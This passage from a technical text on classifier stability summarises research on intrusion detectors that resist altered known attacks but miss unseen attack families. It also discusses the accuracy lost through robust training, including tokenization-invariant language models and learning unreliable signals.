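Even with a well-chosen A(x), a prediction can be stable and wrong. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested whether detectors that withstand altered versions of known attacks also recognise new kinds of attack. Because new attacks are hard to obtain, some researchers use altered ones instead. Zaro had planned to do the same, and included new attacks only as a check.

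The detectors classify network flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two computers. Each flow has 82 features, such as the number, size and timing of the packets. The attacks belong to six families, including password guessing, scans for open ports and floods of traffic that overload a server. Zaro trained a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks, and set each to a false positive rate of about 1%. The results are averages over five runs with different samples of the data.

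In the first test, the attacker could alter 42 features that depend on what the attacker's own computer sends and when. The largest permitted change roughly doubled the value of a typical feature. Zaro tried several attack methods and recorded the lowest detection rate any of them achieved.

In the second test, Zaro removed one family at a time from the training data, retrained each detector and measured how much of that family it caught. The table shows the average over the six families and the results of a smaller version of the test on a second dataset.

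| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families | Second dataset: altered | unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| Boosted trees | 99.7% | 40.2% | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 96.3% | 28.5% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | not tested | not tested |

The two tree ensembles were equally robust on the first dataset, but one caught almost twice as many unseen attacks as the other. The boosted trees detected every flow from one unseen family of floods, probably because the training data still included another kind of flood, but they caught only 10% of the port scans and 4% of the password attacks. Results for a single family could also vary greatly between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of the unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three.

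Weak attacks can't explain the tree ensembles' high scores. Zaro used Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program to search all permitted changes for up to 200 flows per family in each run. The search proved that either ensemble would still detect at least 99.8% of these flows, and at least 98.8% even when the attacker could multiply a typical feature by five.

Most of the altered flows in the main test had values that contradicted each other, such as a bytes-per-second rate that didn't match the total bytes and the duration. Zaro repeated most of the attacks with eight such relationships enforced, and the gap between the two tests remained. Even so, real traffic might not be able to produce every altered flow. Two of the families were very small, with 221 and 32 test flows, but the gap remained without them.

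The two tests measure different things, because an altered flow stays close to an attack that the detector knows, while a new family may look quite different. If the detector classifies a new attack as harmless, the attacker doesn't need to change anything, and that classification may be stable.

Zaro suspects that the tree ensembles were robust because many of their tests use features that the attacker couldn't change, but did not check this. Such ensembles have done much worse in other settings. When Rajhans and Khawarey let the attacker alter every feature slightly, boosted trees had an average accuracy of 0.98 on phishing-address data under one attack but only 0.36 under another. The first attack relies on estimates of the effect of tiny changes, which rarely cross a tree's threshold, so the estimates gave it little guidance. The studies used different data and measures, but both the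 choice of A(x) and the strength of the search can determine whether the same type of classifier looks robust.

### What does stability cost in accuracy?

Stable classifiers are often less accurate on unchanged inputs. Rauter and colleagues' digit classifier lost 3.7 percentage points of accuracy when they trained it against attacks. In Rajhans and Khawarey's experiments, such training lowered a neural network's accuracy on unchanged inputs by 2% to 4% and raised its average accuracy under attack by about 0.08 to 0.12. The loss can have several causes, and only some are reasons to accept less stability.

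One cause of lost accuracy is an A(x) that includes manipulations that change the correct label. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) demonstrates this with artificial data in which the researchers controlled how often a required invariance was correct. When it was mostly incorrect, the network's accuracy fell below about 70%, and its confidence could be off by as much as 25 percentage points. Choosing a better A(x) avoids this loss. The 2025 work on salient information reports that adversarial training which preserves the important content of images improved accuracy both with and without attacks.

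Training a classifier to be stable can also reduce its accuracy when stability itself doesn't require it. Language models read text as short pieces called tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. Ignoring the split loses no information about the text. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) trained models to answer consistently however the prompt was split. They prove that this leaves the best possible model unchanged, but the models they trained still lost some accuracy on standard tests.

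In other cases, the classifier loses a signal that it should not have relied on. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious programs, but recognises 15 of them only by a piece of text that attackers could delete. A detector that is stable under this deletion catches 75, so it seems 15 points worse. The first detector also drops to 75 once attackers delete the text, but until then its 15 extra detections are real. Incer and colleagues kept such detections by running an ordinary detector alongside the monotonic one.

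*Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes a way to find unreliable signals without listing them in advance. A language model learns whatever is frequent, so if its training text repeats that the capital of France is Berlin, it becomes more likely to give that answer. The proposed method instead trains a classifier on data from several environments and looks for features whose best prediction rule is the same in every environment. A signal that predicts the label in one environment but not in another fails this test.

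A signal can also be accurate and lasting but still off limits to a classifier, as when the law forbids pricing insurance by sex. Removing such a signal can lower test accuracy, but so can a badly chosen A(x), so a developer can't tell from test accuracy alone whether to accept the drop.
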